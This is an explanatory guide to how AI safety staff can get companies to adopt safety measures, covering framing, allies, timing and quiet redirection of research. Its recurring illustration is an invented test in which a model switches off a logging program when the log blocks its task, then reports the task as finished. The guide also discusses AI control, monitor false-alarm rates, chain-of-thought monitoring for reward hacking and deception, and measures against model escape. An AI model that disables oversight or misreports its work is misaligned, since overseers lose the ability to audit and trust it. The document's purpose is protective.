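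The study still gives good reason to describe harm in the listener's own product, particularly to a sceptic. The five participants who already championed responsible AI engaged deeply with either kind of story. One participant who worked on code generation and said "I don't really believe in it" recorded no harms in the first round. This participant called a tailored story very implausible, but then conceded that the tool might work badly for non-English code.

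Making stories more dramatic can make them less relevant. When the researchers had a language model rate a larger set of stories, with people checking a sample, it rated 99% of the tailored stories severe, compared with 68% of the plain ones. But it rated 89% of the tailored stories relevant, compared with 98% of the plain ones, because some had become too theatrical. Nahar and colleagues also warn that people may grow numb to extreme stories.

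An evaluator can often avoid this trade-off because she has a real event to describe. For the logging problem, she could retell one of the six failed runs with a customer in it. A bank asks the model to reconcile accounts overnight, the model turns off the log to finish, and in the morning the bank's auditor finds a completed task and two hours with no record. The model does nothing in that story that it didn't do in the test. She should say which details come from the test and which she added as illustration.

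### Attaching it to a goal the listener already has

Many teams already take some safety measures without calling them that. One advocate reminded a product team that it had decided not to run AI on confidential emails, and explained that this was a way to reduce AI harm. The team then had less reason to see responsible AI as an extra burden. Where a company has a written policy, advocates can cite that too, although several preferred to do so only when needed.

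The people Duran and colleagues interviewed often compared responsible AI with security and privacy, which they said their companies took far more seriously. The comparison with security suits the logging problem especially well. Intruders often disable logs to hide what they have done, so security engineers already treat a program that disables logs as suspect, whatever its purpose. They won't need convincing that 1.5% is too often. The comparison suits gradual social harms less well, because there is no attacker looking for a weak point and no single event that counts as a breach.

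Safety staff should connect the problem to a goal the decision-maker already has. For a leader who cared about customer feedback, one advocate proposed having the person who usually brought that feedback also present customers' views on AI risks. Other advocates told product teams that responsible products would win users' trust and stand out in the market. They also tried to sound like partners. One began with a new team by saying they had come to help it ship, not to block it.

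Some advocates stopped using the vocabulary of responsible AI when it provoked opposition. One talked to a product team about good design and the user's point of view instead. When people put more energy into fighting the terms than into the task, another advocate would drop the terms and ask the group to imagine three things going wrong within a year and how they might prevent them. Advocates for other causes also adapt their language. Rice Business' *Advocacy at Work* mentions an environmental advocate who learned to talk about climate change differently to different audiences in the same workplace.

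Renaming a safety problem is legitimate as long as only the label changes. A researcher who calls the logging failure an "audit gap" describes it accurately for an engineer. If she calls it a "minor reliability issue" to get it onto an agenda, she changes the listener's idea of what is at stake. Renaming can also hide safety work. If a team fixes a safety problem under the heading of design quality, managers might not count the fix as safety work when they set the next budget, so the researcher should keep her own record of what it was for.

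### Moral and business language

Employees tend to assume that managers respond best to arguments about money. In *The money or the morals?*, Mayer, Ashford and colleagues (2019) used three surveys and an experiment to test this assumption for social issues such as environmental protection, health care and poverty. They counted an attempt to raise an issue as successful if the manager gave it time, money, other resources or attention.

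The American Psychological Association's press release, *Advocating for social issues at work more likely to succeed* (2019), describes the four designs, three of which were surveys. One survey asked 141 working adults about times they had raised a social issue with management. The other two covered 88 and 305 pairs of employees and managers, with the employee reporting the arguments and the manager reporting the response. In all three surveys, employees were more successful when they used moral language tied to the company's values or mission than when they used economic language or moral language without that tie.

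In the experiment, by contrast, participants found economic arguments more persuasive than moral ones. The researchers asked 170 adults to imagine supervising an employee at a manufacturing company who wanted it to adopt a green technology. Mayer suggested that people in a hypothetical situation answer according to how they think managers ought to decide. He may be right, but the experiment was the only one of the four studies in which the researchers controlled the wording. In the surveys, employees may have used moral language mainly with managers who already agreed with them.

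The effect does not look large either. In *Does the Moral Case Work at Work?*, a conference talk given before the paper came out, Mayer (2016) showed a graph of employees' effectiveness by their use of moral language and fit with the company's mission. The graph's scale ran only from 5 to 6, so the best and worst combinations differed by at most one point. He reported no effect for the business case. In separate studies on hiring for diversity, however, the business case worked better with white men and the moral case worked better with women and members of minorities, which suggests that the listener matters at least as much as the type of argument.

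*Challenging Moral Attitudes With Moral Messages* reports two studies of persuasion outside the workplace. Moral appeals persuaded people more than non-moral ones when their existing attitude rested on moral concerns, and less when it had less of a moral basis. An executive who joined the company because of catastrophic risk and a sales director with a quarterly target may therefore need different versions of the same finding.

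*Language matters* (2021), a master's thesis on socially responsible purchasing at the Dutch IT company Solvinity, found that employees used moral language for requests that cost little and economic language for expensive ones. The finance chief said he would choose a cheaper option over a more ethical one. The interviews, all at one firm, don't show which kind of language succeeded.

Overall, the evidence favours a moral argument when the company has publicly committed to the value in question and the listener seems to share it. If the chief executive has promised that customers can audit everything the model does, the evaluator can point out that the logging failure breaks that promise, which is both a moral and a business argument. Without such a commitment, she is safer starting from the listener's own targets.

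Mayer and colleagues also found that moral language worked because managers expected to feel guilty if they refused. The researchers found no similar role for a wish to do good. An evaluator should use moral language sparingly, because a manager who feels guilty after every conversation with her may start avoiding her.

### Proposing a next step with its cost

A listener who accepts the problem will want to know what to do about it. If the evaluator has no answer, the listener will find it easiest to thank her and wait. The advocate with the red table had a timeline and a staffing request ready before the executives asked. Others looked for what one of them called "the next best thing", a smaller measure the team could adopt now.

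A proposal needs a named person to decide, a deadline, the cost of acting and the expected harm of doing nothing. The evaluator with the logging result might have these figures, all of them invented for illustration:

| Quantity | Figure | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate | 6 of 400 runs in which the log blocked the task, or 1.5% | Measured, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.6% to 3.2% |
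| Exposure | 10,000 blocked tasks a day | Forecast of 2 million tasks a day, of which 0.5% meet a blocking log |
| Expected failures | 150 a day, or 4,500 in the first 30 days | 1.5% of 10,000, with a range of about 60 to 320 a day |
| Cost of removing access to the logging controls | $16,000 and no delay | Six engineer-days at $2,000, plus $4,000 to repeat the test |
| Cost of retraining the model | $4.5 million | Three weeks' delay at $1.5 million a week |

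She could write the result up as a warning:

> Recent evaluations found worrying evidence that the model undermines human oversight, a recognised precursor to loss of control. Launching on schedule would be irresponsible and contrary to responsible-AI principles. We urge leadership to prioritise this issue and delay the launch until we understand the behaviour better.

Or she could write it up as a request:

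> In 6 of 400 test runs where a logging program blocked its task, the model switched the program off and reported the task as finished. At forecast usage, this would happen about 150 times a day (range 60 to 320). We tell customers they can audit everything the model does, but in these cases they could not. We ask the head of training to approve, by Thursday, removing the model's access to the logging controls. The change would take two engineers three days, and we need one more day to repeat the test. The launch date can stay the same. This change deals with the logs but does not explain why the model hid what it did, and the model might treat other safeguards the same way. Retraining would delay the launch by about three weeks. We will test five other safeguards by Monday and ask the review group to decide then whether to retrain.

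Even if everything in the warning is true, a busy executive can agree with it and do nothing. Readers cannot tell whether the model failed once or in every run, "leadership" does not identify a specific person, and the only remedy is a delay of unknown length. The request gives one person a small decision to make this week and leaves the larger one open. Nobody has tested the two texts against each other, but the request follows what the advocates described, and its remark about customers uses the kind of fit that Mayer and colleagues found helpful.

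The request's figures can also be used against it. The 150 failures a day are only 0.0075% of all tasks, and a product manager who wants to launch will probably quote that percentage. The evaluator should give it herself and explain that it is little comfort because the model reports these tasks as finished, so ordinary monitoring would miss them. She should also say that 0.5% is a guess at the share of tasks that are blocked. If the true share is 2%, there will be 600 failures a day.

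A clean repeat of the test would not prove that the problem is gone. When a test produces no failures in *n* independent runs, the true failure rate could still be as high as roughly 3/*n* at 95% confidence. For 400 runs that is 0.75%, or 75 failures a day at the forecast exposure. If the head of training wants more certainty than that, the evaluator needs to ask for more runs now, before everyone considers the matter closed.

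### Whether business framing makes safety conditional on profit

Critics of business framing can make their case with the same figures. Removing access to the logging controls costs $16,000 and would prevent up to 4,500 failures in the first month, so it pays for itself if each failure costs the company more than about $3.60. Retraining costs $4.5 million, so it pays for itself over the same month only if each failure costs the company at least $1,000. If a missing log mostly harms a customer's clients, the company's own loss may be close to zero. An employee who has always defended safety as good business then has no business case to make, after teaching her managers to expect one.

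The finance chief at Solvinity already held that position, and the intern whose team had to prove that a harmful feature would lose the company money was dealing with its consequences. Business language may also change how colleagues think. Kodapanakkal et al., in *Moral Frames Are Persuasive and Moralize Attitude*, found that moral arguments persuade people and make them see the subject as a moral one. A team that hears only about customer trust may come to treat safety as one product feature among many, and drop it when customers lose interest.

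Staff can make a business argument for one request and still put other reasons on record. If removing the access also protects sales, refusing to say so would leave the failure in place just to keep the argument purely moral. Moral arguments are conditional too, since they seem to depend on the company's professed values and on a manager's capacity for guilt, and a new chief executive could change both.

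This reply is convincing for cheap repairs, which make up a good deal of everyday safety work. It is much weaker for measures that cost more than they will ever earn, including some of the most important precautions against catastrophic risks. For these, the claim that safety pays is likely to be false, and colleagues who catch an evaluator exaggerating it will doubt her test results as well. Concern about integrity also makes people reluctant to argue from values they don't hold, according to *Willingness to Use Moral Reframing*, Isiminger and Giner-Sorolla's study of 249 American liberals.

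She can check her memo by asking whether she would still make the request if the business argument turned out to be wrong. If she would, the memo should also explain why. In the logging case, customer trust is reason enough to remove the access, but it probably won't justify the three-week delay. To justify the delay, she has to tell the review group plainly that a model that hides its actions from a log may do the same where the harm is far greater, and ask whether avoiding that risk is worth $4.5 million.

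## Choosing whom to persuade, when, and with which allies

A clear request that states the resources needed and a deadline still fails if it goes to someone who can't grant it, or if it arrives a month after the team has settled its plan. The person raising an issue also has to decide whom to ask, who should back the request, when to make it, and whether to raise it privately or in a formal meeting.

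In their 2001 hospital study, Dutton, Ashford, O'Neill and Lawrence asked 42 managers about both failed and successful attempts. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's summary, the managers described three kinds of moves. Packaging moves concern content, such as presenting an issue as a business plan or linking it to other goals. Involvement moves bring in peers and superiors, formally or informally. Process moves include using formal channels, studying the issue before raising it, and judging when to persist and when to involve others.

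All the managers worked at one hospital and were explaining past events. Someone whose proposal failed may prefer to blame the timing rather than the proposal itself. The study therefore shows what experienced managers believe separates success from failure, but not how much each move contributes.

Dutton, Ashford and colleagues also asked middle managers what makes a setting favourable for raising an issue. The managers most often named top management's willingness to listen and a supportive culture. An employee can rarely change either, but she can often choose which manager to approach.

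### Who owns the decision

The owner of a decision is the person whose agreement is enough to make the change happen. Job titles are a poor guide to who that is, so an employee can ask who approved the last similar change, whose budget paid for it and who could have reversed it. The table below is an inference from the usual path to release, and companies differ.

| Request | Who can usually grant it | When it is easiest to grant |
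|---|---|---|
| Another test | Head of evaluation | While the team is writing its test plan |
| Different training data | Research lead | Before the main training run |
| Less access for the model to other systems | Head of training, or the product's lead engineer | Before final testing, since a later change means repeating tests |
| Release to fewer customers at first | Head of product | Before sales staff promise access |
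| A later launch | Senior executives | Before the company announces a date |

An executive who receives a technical request will often ask a trusted engineer whether it is sound, so it helps to speak to that engineer first. The engineer may also know why the executive turned down a similar request before. One practitioner interviewed for *Strategies for Increasing Corporate Responsible AI Prioritization* (Wang, Datta and Dickerson, 2024) said executives resist because they don't want to set a precedent that others will hold them to, and because earlier efforts may not have produced results. A trial with an end date reduces the worry about precedent.

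The adviser doesn't have to share the employee's cause. The management scholar Jennifer Howard-Grenville studied a chip manufacturer where one blunt and sarcastic engineering manager worked hard on cutting greenhouse gases. He converted all the emissions data into "bull years", supposedly the time a cattle feedlot would need to produce methane with the same effect. She thought his flippancy may have helped him win over sceptics, who could see that he wasn't a crusader.

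### When the plan is still open

At the same manufacturer, which Howard-Grenville calls Chipco, one problem was raised too late to develop a better solution. In 1992 the company needed a way to treat a new and highly toxic liquid waste. Better technologies would have taken about a year and a half to develop, so engineers chose the one that was ready. It caused frequent factory shutdowns, and by then they could only make small improvements to it.

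Chipco developed a new manufacturing process about every two years, so a group that missed one round could prepare for the next. AI developers also work in rounds, so an evaluator who finds a problem two weeks before launch can ask for a quick repair now and bring the larger change to the research leads before they design the next model.

Asking early is harder where a company has many projects. A practitioner in finance told Wang and colleagues that thousands of teams were working on thousands of models, and that 80% of the models he dealt with were never put to use. Safety staff there could not join every project at the start. A frontier developer trains far fewer large models, so its safety staff should find it easier to follow each one from the beginning.

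Several practitioners attached their requests to changes that were already under way. One used a move to new hardware to make a responsible-AI change. Another suggested that a team already paying to curate its data should also check it for fairness. When a product was nearly finished, one practitioner negotiated "time-boxes", in which the team postponed deployment by a fixed number of weeks and had to show effort on responsible AI in that time. Teams accepted the delay because they knew when it would end. But a requirement to show effort is hard to enforce, and effort doesn't help users if the problem remains, so a time-box should also include a result the team has to reach.

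### Getting better over several attempts

*Developing Issue-Selling Effectiveness over Time* (Howard-Grenville, 2007) covers six years of attempts by Chipco's environmental group to influence the company's manufacturing processes. The group had three managers and eight engineers, while about 1,500 engineers in the company's dominant technology group were designing those processes. Howard-Grenville spent nine months in the environmental group as a full-time student intern. She also held 26 interviews about earlier attempts and studied company records, according to innovations-report's *To change a company practice, argue in language of target group*.

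Howard-Grenville's *Getting In*, an earlier conference paper, compares seven of the group's projects. Participants judged three successes and four failures, and the environmental staff and the technology engineers almost always agreed on the verdicts. She sorted the sellers' moves into framing, negotiating support and mobilising resources. Framing meant giving data, drawing comparisons and managing expectations. It made up 48% to 67% of the recorded moves in the successes and 21% to 37% in the failures.

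In one of the successes, the environmental staff wanted to remove a visible but harmless plume from factory exhaust. A manufacturing manager on the company's environmental council asked whether public perception was worth $500,000 per plant. The staff gathered figures on complaints and on the cost of a similar problem the company had handled badly. At the next meeting, they began with the poor performance of the exhaust equipment and left public concern to the second page. The council eventually agreed. Its chair said the key had been the similarity to an earlier odour problem, which had cost about $11 million to solve.

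A project to capture waste gas began in the same year and failed. A senior manager had approved it, and its supporters put most of their effort into procedures and resources. They assumed everyone could see why it was needed. When technical problems arose, hardly anyone outside the environmental group supported it.

Howard-Grenville's 2007 paper attributes the group's progress to slowly gathering assets and adjusting its moves after earlier attempts. For one late project, a manager had obtained a third of a technology engineer's time and some of the technology group's money. Howard-Grenville calls the whole process "resourcing". In this account, a seller's move works when it draws on ideas the listeners already use to decide what deserves attention.

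Seven projects at one company are not enough to prove that framing caused the successes. All three successes came late, when the group had more experience and a formal council to approve its work. Chipco's executives had also asked for environmental improvements after regulators restricted some chemicals and permit problems delayed factories, so the group had a mandate that some safety staff lack. Still, the gas project failed despite having the same council and a senior manager's approval. A new safety team could start with a request that is small enough to win and gives it something to use next time, such as a contact in the training team or an agreed format for test results.

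### How colleagues keep a rejected idea alive

A refusal is often temporary. *The Voice Cultivation Process* (Satterstrom, Kerrissey and DiBenigno, 2021) tracked 208 ideas that people on a healthcare team spanning several professions raised with those above them over 31 months. The team rejected most of the ideas at the time, but later adopted 49 that it had seemed to reject, sometimes after the person who proposed the idea had left or stopped pressing for it.

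*Voice is not enough*, a later review by Satterstrom, Vogus and colleagues (2024), gives four common reasons for an idea's first rejection. Listeners thought the idea unimportant or unworkable, or they didn't understand the work of the person proposing it. Some people with more power didn't want to give up tasks they regarded as theirs, and others didn't want to take on new ones. Better wording may overcome the first two reasons, but the last two call for a different division of work.

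The researchers found five ways in which colleagues kept ideas going. The logging examples are invented.

| Pathway | What people do | In the logging case |
|---|---|---|
| Allyship | Team members repeatedly defend the idea as legitimate | A second evaluator asks about untested safeguards at every review |
| Persistence | The first proposer keeps raising it, and others help develop it | The evaluator returns with a cheaper version of the test |
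| Co-crafting | Those giving up work and those taking it on design the change together | Training engineers and evaluators divide the extra tests between them |
| Problematising | Someone raises a specific difficulty, and the team solves it | An engineer says the tests slow down training, so the team runs them overnight |
| Catalysing | A new shock revives a stalled idea | Another company reports that its model disabled a log |

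The 49 ideas took between 41 and 74 weeks to go from first mention to adoption. That is too slow for a launch two weeks away, but it may be fast enough for the next model. The study covers only one team, and colleagues may have revived the ideas that were most likely to succeed anyway. Still, it gives safety staff a reason to write down a rejected request, the objection to it, and the name of someone else who understands it, because anyone who wants to revive the idea after an incident will need all three.

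### Private or formal, alone or together

In a private conversation, an executive can ask basic questions and change his mind without an audience. The employee also learns which objection matters most. But an executive's private promise doesn't bind anyone else, and colleagues can't revive an idea they never heard. Satterstrom and her co-authors stress that the ideas in their study survived because people had raised them in front of the team.

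For most requests, it makes sense to talk privately first and then ask for the decision in a meeting where minutes are taken. This order matters most when agreeing would mean admitting a mistake. If a manager has already promised not to keep minutes or tell anyone, the employee should treat the manager's support as goodwill and keep seeking a decision.

*From an Uncoordinated Cacophony to a Coordinated Harmony* (2025) distinguishes coordinated collective voice from the sum of individual voices. Ten engineers who complain separately about the logs leave their manager with ten people to placate, but if they agree on one change and one date, he has a single proposal to accept or refuse.

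In experiments described in the 2024 review by Satterstrom and colleagues, people rated an idea more highly when a single colleague publicly endorsed it and credited its author. Both the author and the colleague gained status. The experiments measured ratings, so they don't show that managers adopt endorsed ideas more often.

The most useful allies are the people who would have to do or fund the work, because their support answers the objection that the request is easy to make when others bear the burden. Having many allies achieves little by itself. A team at Chipco that considered recycling an acid drew on ten kinds of expertise and seven sites, and participants still judged the project a failure. The team had not agreed on what the problem was. Environmental staff talked about salts in the wastewater, while a manufacturing manager predicted that the finance staff would find no return on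 the investment.

### What has moved companies, and who can use it

Some requests fail because the company has no reason to give safety more priority. Wang and colleagues asked what had given companies such a reason in the past. Between July and September 2023, they interviewed 16 people from 13 companies in industries including finance, healthcare, entertainment and electronics. Ten were scientists or engineers, two worked on products, and four were managers or executives.

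| What moved the company | Who can use it | What interviewees reported | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publicity | Journalists, and people who maintain databases of AI incidents | All 16 named fear of bad press | One company kept quiet about its responsible-AI work to avoid criticism |
| Customers | Consumers and business clients | Finance and healthcare companies seemed to care most about customers' trust | Its force varies by industry |
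| Regulation | Lawmakers and regulators | Companies feared fines, and some did more than the law required to head off stricter rules | Unclear rules can make companies wary of the work itself |
| Funding | Founders, investors and grant-makers | Grants gave some teams time for longer projects | Support tends to shrink when the economy weakens |
| Competition | Staff making the internal case | Some companies wanted to stand apart from rivals that had cut responsible-AI teams | A company can claim to be responsible without doing much |
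| Culture and individuals | Executives and respected colleagues | One chief executive took up the subject after attending a conference | One person's wish was enough mainly in small or hierarchical companies |
| Ease | Staff designing the change | Teams adopted easy measures far more readily | Easy measures may leave the main problem alone |

Safety staff can use several of these methods without contacting anyone outside the company. One interviewee said that pointing to other companies' failures had been the most effective argument. An evaluator can cite a published incident at another company, pass on a question that a customer has already asked, or ask the legal team how a coming rule would apply. Giving a journalist the test result would go beyond quiet influence. Prompting a customer to complain would too, in practice, because a manager who found out would stop trusting her.

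Outside advisers may also have more freedom than insiders. An interviewee in finance had heard that they find it easier to push things through. If the company already employs an external tester, the evaluator can propose adding the logging problem to the tester's official assignment.

Wang and colleagues found their interviewees through personal contacts, social media and referrals, and asked them about successes, so the interviews show which levers people remember working but give little evidence of how often each one fails. Two of the three authors worked for a company in the responsible-AI business. The levers that matter most may also differ at a frontier developer.

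### One request, two routes

Suppose the head of training has removed the model's access to the logging controls. The evaluator now wants the company to keep a second copy of every log where no model can change it. She raises this with the vice-president for product at the weekly launch meeting, eight days before launch.

The vice-president refuses in front of a dozen people. Building the copy before launch would take three weeks and cost $4.5 million, as much as retraining the model. The immediate fault has been dealt with, and if he grants this delay, other teams will ask for theirs. The evaluator could write to the chief executive that evening, but instead she asks the vice-president privately what he would need to agree. He says he likes the idea and objects only to moving the date.

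His answer shows that she took the request to the wrong person. He controls the launch date, but the head of infrastructure controls the logs, and her team will settle the design of a new logging system in five weeks. The evaluator first visits the engineer designing it, who points out that a second copy would contain customers' confidential data. They work out with a privacy lawyer how soon to delete the copy. A sales manager adds that a bank has already asked whether the model can alter its own records.

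Before the design meeting, the evaluator tells the vice-president what she will ask for, so he has no reason to think she is evading his refusal. At the meeting, the engineer presents the proposal and the evaluator supplies the test result. Adding the copy to a system the team is building anyway takes 20 engineer-days, or $40,000, and the head of infrastructure approves it.

The second route costs less than a hundredth as much as the first, although the risk is the same. It also leaves customers without the second copy for several months. If the evaluator thinks a missing log could contribute to severe harm in that time, she should still take the launch date to the release review group and tell the vice-president she is doing so.

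### Three ways to lose support

If an employee goes over her manager's head too early, the manager has to defend himself before he has considered the problem, and the executive usually lacks the background to decide. An early sign of this is that the executive forwards her message to the manager and asks him to deal with it. She can usually avoid this by giving the manager a specific request and a date, then telling him whom she will approach if he can't decide. However, Satterstrom and colleagues noted in a 2024 review that healthcare staff may need to bypass a frontline manager to find someone with the power to act. An employee should also go higher at once if harm is imminent, the manager is concealing the problem, or company rules require it.

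A project that relies on a single sponsor, a senior person who backs the work with their own standing, loses all its senior support if that person leaves. If each executive has a 20% chance of leaving or changing jobs within a year, adding a second sponsor reduces the chance of losing all senior support that year from 20% to 4%. This assumes their departures are independent, but a reorganisation can remove both at once. The warning signs are that nobody except the sponsor can explain why the project exists, or that no document records the sponsor's approval. Wijen (2007) followed a company for five years as it moved successfully towards environmentally sustainable business and then reversed course after several critical events. He concluded that companies have to make such work part of the organisation. For a safety team, that means getting the sponsor to assign a budget and a permanent owner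 while they still have the authority.

A coalition, a group of people who back a request together, can also start to look like a faction. Colleagues begin to expect the same six people to object to every launch, and treat each new finding as part of an old dispute. Two signs of this are that managers ask who else is involved before they ask what the test found, and that product staff stop inviting members to early discussions. None of these studies measured how often this happens. The remedy most likely to work is to form a new group for each request, include someone the request would burden, and disband when the decision is made. Members should also say when a launch looks safe to them, since a manager has little reason to consult people who always object.

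## Redirecting research and product work towards safety

Safety staff need allies when a change requires someone else's agreement. But they make many decisions largely on their own, such as which question to study next, what to record during an experiment, and how to set up a tool that other teams use. Through these choices they can make a company's systems safer without disputing its strategy. Changing what a project studies, builds or tests from within it is called quiet redirection.

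Rohin Shah and Neel Nanda, who both quietly redirect work towards safety at Google DeepMind, have given the fullest accounts of doing so at a frontier developer. Both have an interest in believing that it works, and nobody outside the company has counted how many of their teams' proposals reached a product. The evidence on scientists who run unofficial projects is firmer, but it comes from ordinary corporate research.

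### Why useful measures wait

Shah heads the company's work on the safety and alignment of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across most intellectual work. In an interview recorded in December 2025 and released in 2026, he told 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation with a podcast, that his team has plenty of ideas and knows what it needs to do, but that getting the ideas into the product is harder. Wiblin, the interviewer, summarised this as a shift in the bottleneck from finding the ideal approach to getting obviously useful work adopted in a complicated organisation. Over the previous year or two, Shah's team had come to need more people who would see such work through, and more software engineering relative to machine-learning research.

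Shah explained the difficulty using the example of Gemini, the company's main model. The company has to produce a single set of weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, and run them on a single system. The model must follow instructions, refuse dangerous requests, answer quickly, work in many languages and meet perhaps a hundred such requirements. A change that improves safety can make the model worse at something unrelated, so every change needs a lot of checking and the company can make only a few at a time. Filters outside the model are easier to update, but they can't fix everything.

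He therefore advises people to treat an AI company as apathetic, even though he thinks his own does care, and to spell out exactly what it needs to do and show why that won't interfere with its other requirements. His role is advisory. If he thinks something is wrong with a model, he tells his manager, Anca Dragan, who also co-leads the later stages of Gemini's training. If she agrees, she can recommend against launching it, but Google's chief executive can overrule them both.

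Shah's explanation is plausible, but a company that didn't care about safety would also turn down most safety requests and say it was busy. An employee can tell the difference by checking whether the company regularly finds time for equally disruptive commercial changes. If it does, it doesn't lack capacity.

### Four places to change the work

Staff usually have the most freedom in choosing a research question. In September 2025 Nanda, who works on interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) and reports to Shah, told 80,000 Hours that the safety team has considerable autonomy over what it works on. It can start on a problem it expects to become urgent in six or twelve months. Getting a technique into a production model is much harder.

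The choice of research question affects whether anyone uses the answer. Shah said his team seldom adopts outside research that only explains a phenomenon, because adopting any research takes so much work. It wants a solution or a way to measure the problem. The evaluator with the logging result could ask why the model concealed what it did, which might take a year to answer. Or she could ask which other safeguards it disables when they block a task, and what easy change would prevent that. That work is more likely to affect the next release. Somebody should still study the concealment, and Shah agreed that such explanatory research is worth doing.

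Conceptual research can also succeed when it helps with something the company already plans to do. Shah found that the most useful outside work was on AI control, which aims to prevent a model from causing serious harm even if the model is trying to cause it. Google DeepMind had always planned to monitor its models, and Redwood Research, a group that specialises in control, provided a way to judge how well different monitoring arrangements would work.

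Adding a safety measurement to somebody else's experiment takes fewer resources than running a new one. Suppose the training team tests every saved version of the model on 20,000 tasks, and in 0.5% of them a log blocks the task. The evaluator then gets 100 relevant runs per version and only has to write a script that checks whether the log stayed on. If the model still switches off the log in 1.5% of such runs, she has a 78% chance of seeing at least one failure (1 − 0.985¹⁰⁰). Four versions give her 400 runs, as many as her original test, though she can pool them only if the failure rate hasn't changed between versions. However, she sees only the situations that the training team's tasks contain.

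Safety staff can also make a safeguard the default in a shared tool. Engineers might start every experiment from a template that saves a copy of the log where the model can't reach it. To turn the copy off, they would have to give a reason. Most will leave it on because they are busy. The evaluator needs the template's maintainer to agree, but she doesn't have to persuade each project separately.

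Defaults can remain in place after the reasons for them have changed. Shah recalled that two or three years earlier, people in the field liked the idea of adding more writing about alignment to a model's training data, so that the model could help with alignment research. Opinion has since moved towards filtering such material out, because a model might learn from it how to play a malicious AI or which safeguards to expect. A default should therefore have a named owner and a review date.

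The remaining option is for safety staff to implement changes that nobody else has time for. Nanda said it is much easier to get colleagues to accept a pull request (a finished code change that needs only their approval) than to get busy engineers to build something. If the evaluators themselves write and test the change that removes the model's access to the logging controls, the head of training only has to find time for a review.

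This also gives influence to people who dislike office politics. According to Nanda, most people who improve safety at Google DeepMind don't spend their time persuading executives. A few senior staff deal with the rest of the organisation, and the others supply them with working code, cheaper methods and evidence that a technique has no bad side effects. The safety team also set up a small engineering group just to speed up its research, which Nanda considered very effective.

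### What makes a measure easy to accept

According to Nanda, the people who run a frontier model judge a safety technique by whether it solves a problem they care about, whether it damages performance, how much it adds to the cost of running the model, and how much work it takes to build in.

He illustrated the last test with Golden Gate Claude, a version of Anthropic's model that kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge after researchers amplified the concept inside it. Doing the same to Gemini with the concept of being ethical would add very little computation, but engineers would have to alter highly optimised code that many teams share, and each team would have to check whether the change broke its own work.

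The following ranking combines Nanda's and Shah's remarks. The order is approximate, and Shah's examples concern research that outsiders offer to the company.

| Measure | What it affects | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| New test or metric | The evaluation process | Somebody has to care about the result |
| Monitor or filter that reads the model's text | Software around the model | False alarms, and delay for the user |
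| Extra data for the later stages of training | The model's weights | It may make the model worse at something unrelated |
| Change to the model's internal state as it runs | Shared code for running the model | Many teams have to check their own work |
| New model architecture | Initial training and everything after it | Nearly everyone has to agree |

Researchers often forget to check for false alarms. Suppose the company had kept the model's access to the logging controls and installed a monitor instead. At the forecast 2 million tasks a day, the monitor would have about 150 real failures to catch. If it caught them all but also wrongly flagged 1% of the other tasks, staff would receive roughly 20,000 false alarms a day. Fewer than one alarm in 130 would be real, and staff would soon switch the monitor off. If it wrongly flagged only 0.01%, there would be about 200 false alarms a day, and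 about 43% of all alarms would be real. Readers can't tell which of these monitors a paper is describing if it reports only how many failures the monitor catches.

A safety measure is also easier to introduce if other people want it for their own reasons. Nanda gave the example of reward hacking, in which a model scores well in training without doing what its developers wanted. Product teams dislike reward hacking because it makes the model less useful. Monitoring the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, can help catch it. Once that monitor is running, safety staff can ask to have it check for deception too, which is a much smaller request than a new system. Nanda thought this would work even at companies with little interest in safety.

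Nanda thought it was wrong to assume that the company would already have built such a monitor. Hardly anyone in a large company has the job of looking for useful things that nobody is doing, whereas traders compete to find mispriced shares. Machine-learning researchers also tend to work on the problems in front of them. A safety team can therefore find measures that nobody objects to but that would otherwise take years or never happen.

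Some measures can't be adopted until others see the need for them. Nanda wanted his team to have these ready by then, because fixes written while they are delaying a launch are usually shallower. In the company's own tests, for instance, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached an early-warning level for helping with cyberattacks, which created interest in safeguards before the model reached the level the company considered dangerous.

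Nanda also recommended becoming a technical adviser whom decision-makers trust, which involves telling them when a fear is exaggerated as well as when it is justified. He attributed much of Shah's influence at Google DeepMind to this approach. The approach depends on decision-makers wanting advice, and Nanda's evidence comes from a company that has employed a safety team for many years.

### Ten employees in a careless company

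In *Ten people on the inside*, a January 2025 post, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research considered what safety staff could do with far less support. He imagined an AI company in a great hurry whose leaders profess concern about the risks but do little about them. Ten of its employees are seriously worried that its models may be misaligned, meaning that the models pursue aims their developers didn't intend. The company lets people do work they think is worthwhile, so the ten have some freedom, but they have little political capital. They keep their jobs only as long as leaving them alone is less trouble than firing them.

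The ten could look for evidence of the danger, install measures that make it harder for a model to escape or do serious damage, and try to produce a model that they would be more comfortable relying on. Whatever they install has to need little computing power, because they don't have much. It also has to be easy for others to comply with, because colleagues will remove anything that makes their own work harder. The ten can still use complicated methods if the complexity stays inside their team. Researchers elsewhere can help by developing techniques for the ten to adopt.

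Evidence of danger may win over fewer colleagues than the ten would hope. Google DeepMind used to ask its researchers what had changed their minds about safety. Shah recalled that all but one named an advance in AI capabilities, such as OpenAI's GPT-4.

Shlegeris sometimes imagined the ten having 3% of the company's computing power, a figure debated in the replies to *Ten people on the inside*. If the company has about 1,000 researchers, ten are 1% of them, so 1% is the natural starting point and any larger share needs a reason. The table adds a hypothetical computing budget of $10 billion a year.

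| Share | Basis | Computing power per person, relative to other researchers | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | Shlegeris's figure | About 3.1 times as much | $300 million |
| 1% | Ten of 1,000 researchers | The same | $100 million |
| 0.3% | Shah's estimate in the replies | About 0.3 times as much | $30 million |

The commenter who had persuaded Shlegeris to raise the figure argued that some of the team's work would be easy to justify for more than one reason. Monitoring how employees use the company's models, for example, also helps with security. A team might then get more than its headcount suggests. Another commenter doubted that a rushed company would spend so much on a subject it didn't care about and thought 3% was probably more than OpenAI once promised its own team for controlling highly advanced AI.

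Shah lowered the figure because safety staff need less computing power than the people who train new models, and because their work is presumably worth less to the company, since otherwise other researchers would already be doing it. The second reason is doubtful if Nanda is right that companies overlook many useful things. But Shah didn't think the number mattered much, because a team could do useful safety work with 0.3%.

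Shah objected more strongly to the idea of measures that make nobody's work harder, because he thought almost none exist. Even asking colleagues for information takes up their time. Someone replied that he was generalising from Google, whose systems are unusually complicated. Shah thought one likely exception was reviewing records of the company's internal model use after the fact, especially if the same review produced something the company wanted. A team in this position should probably start with such a review.

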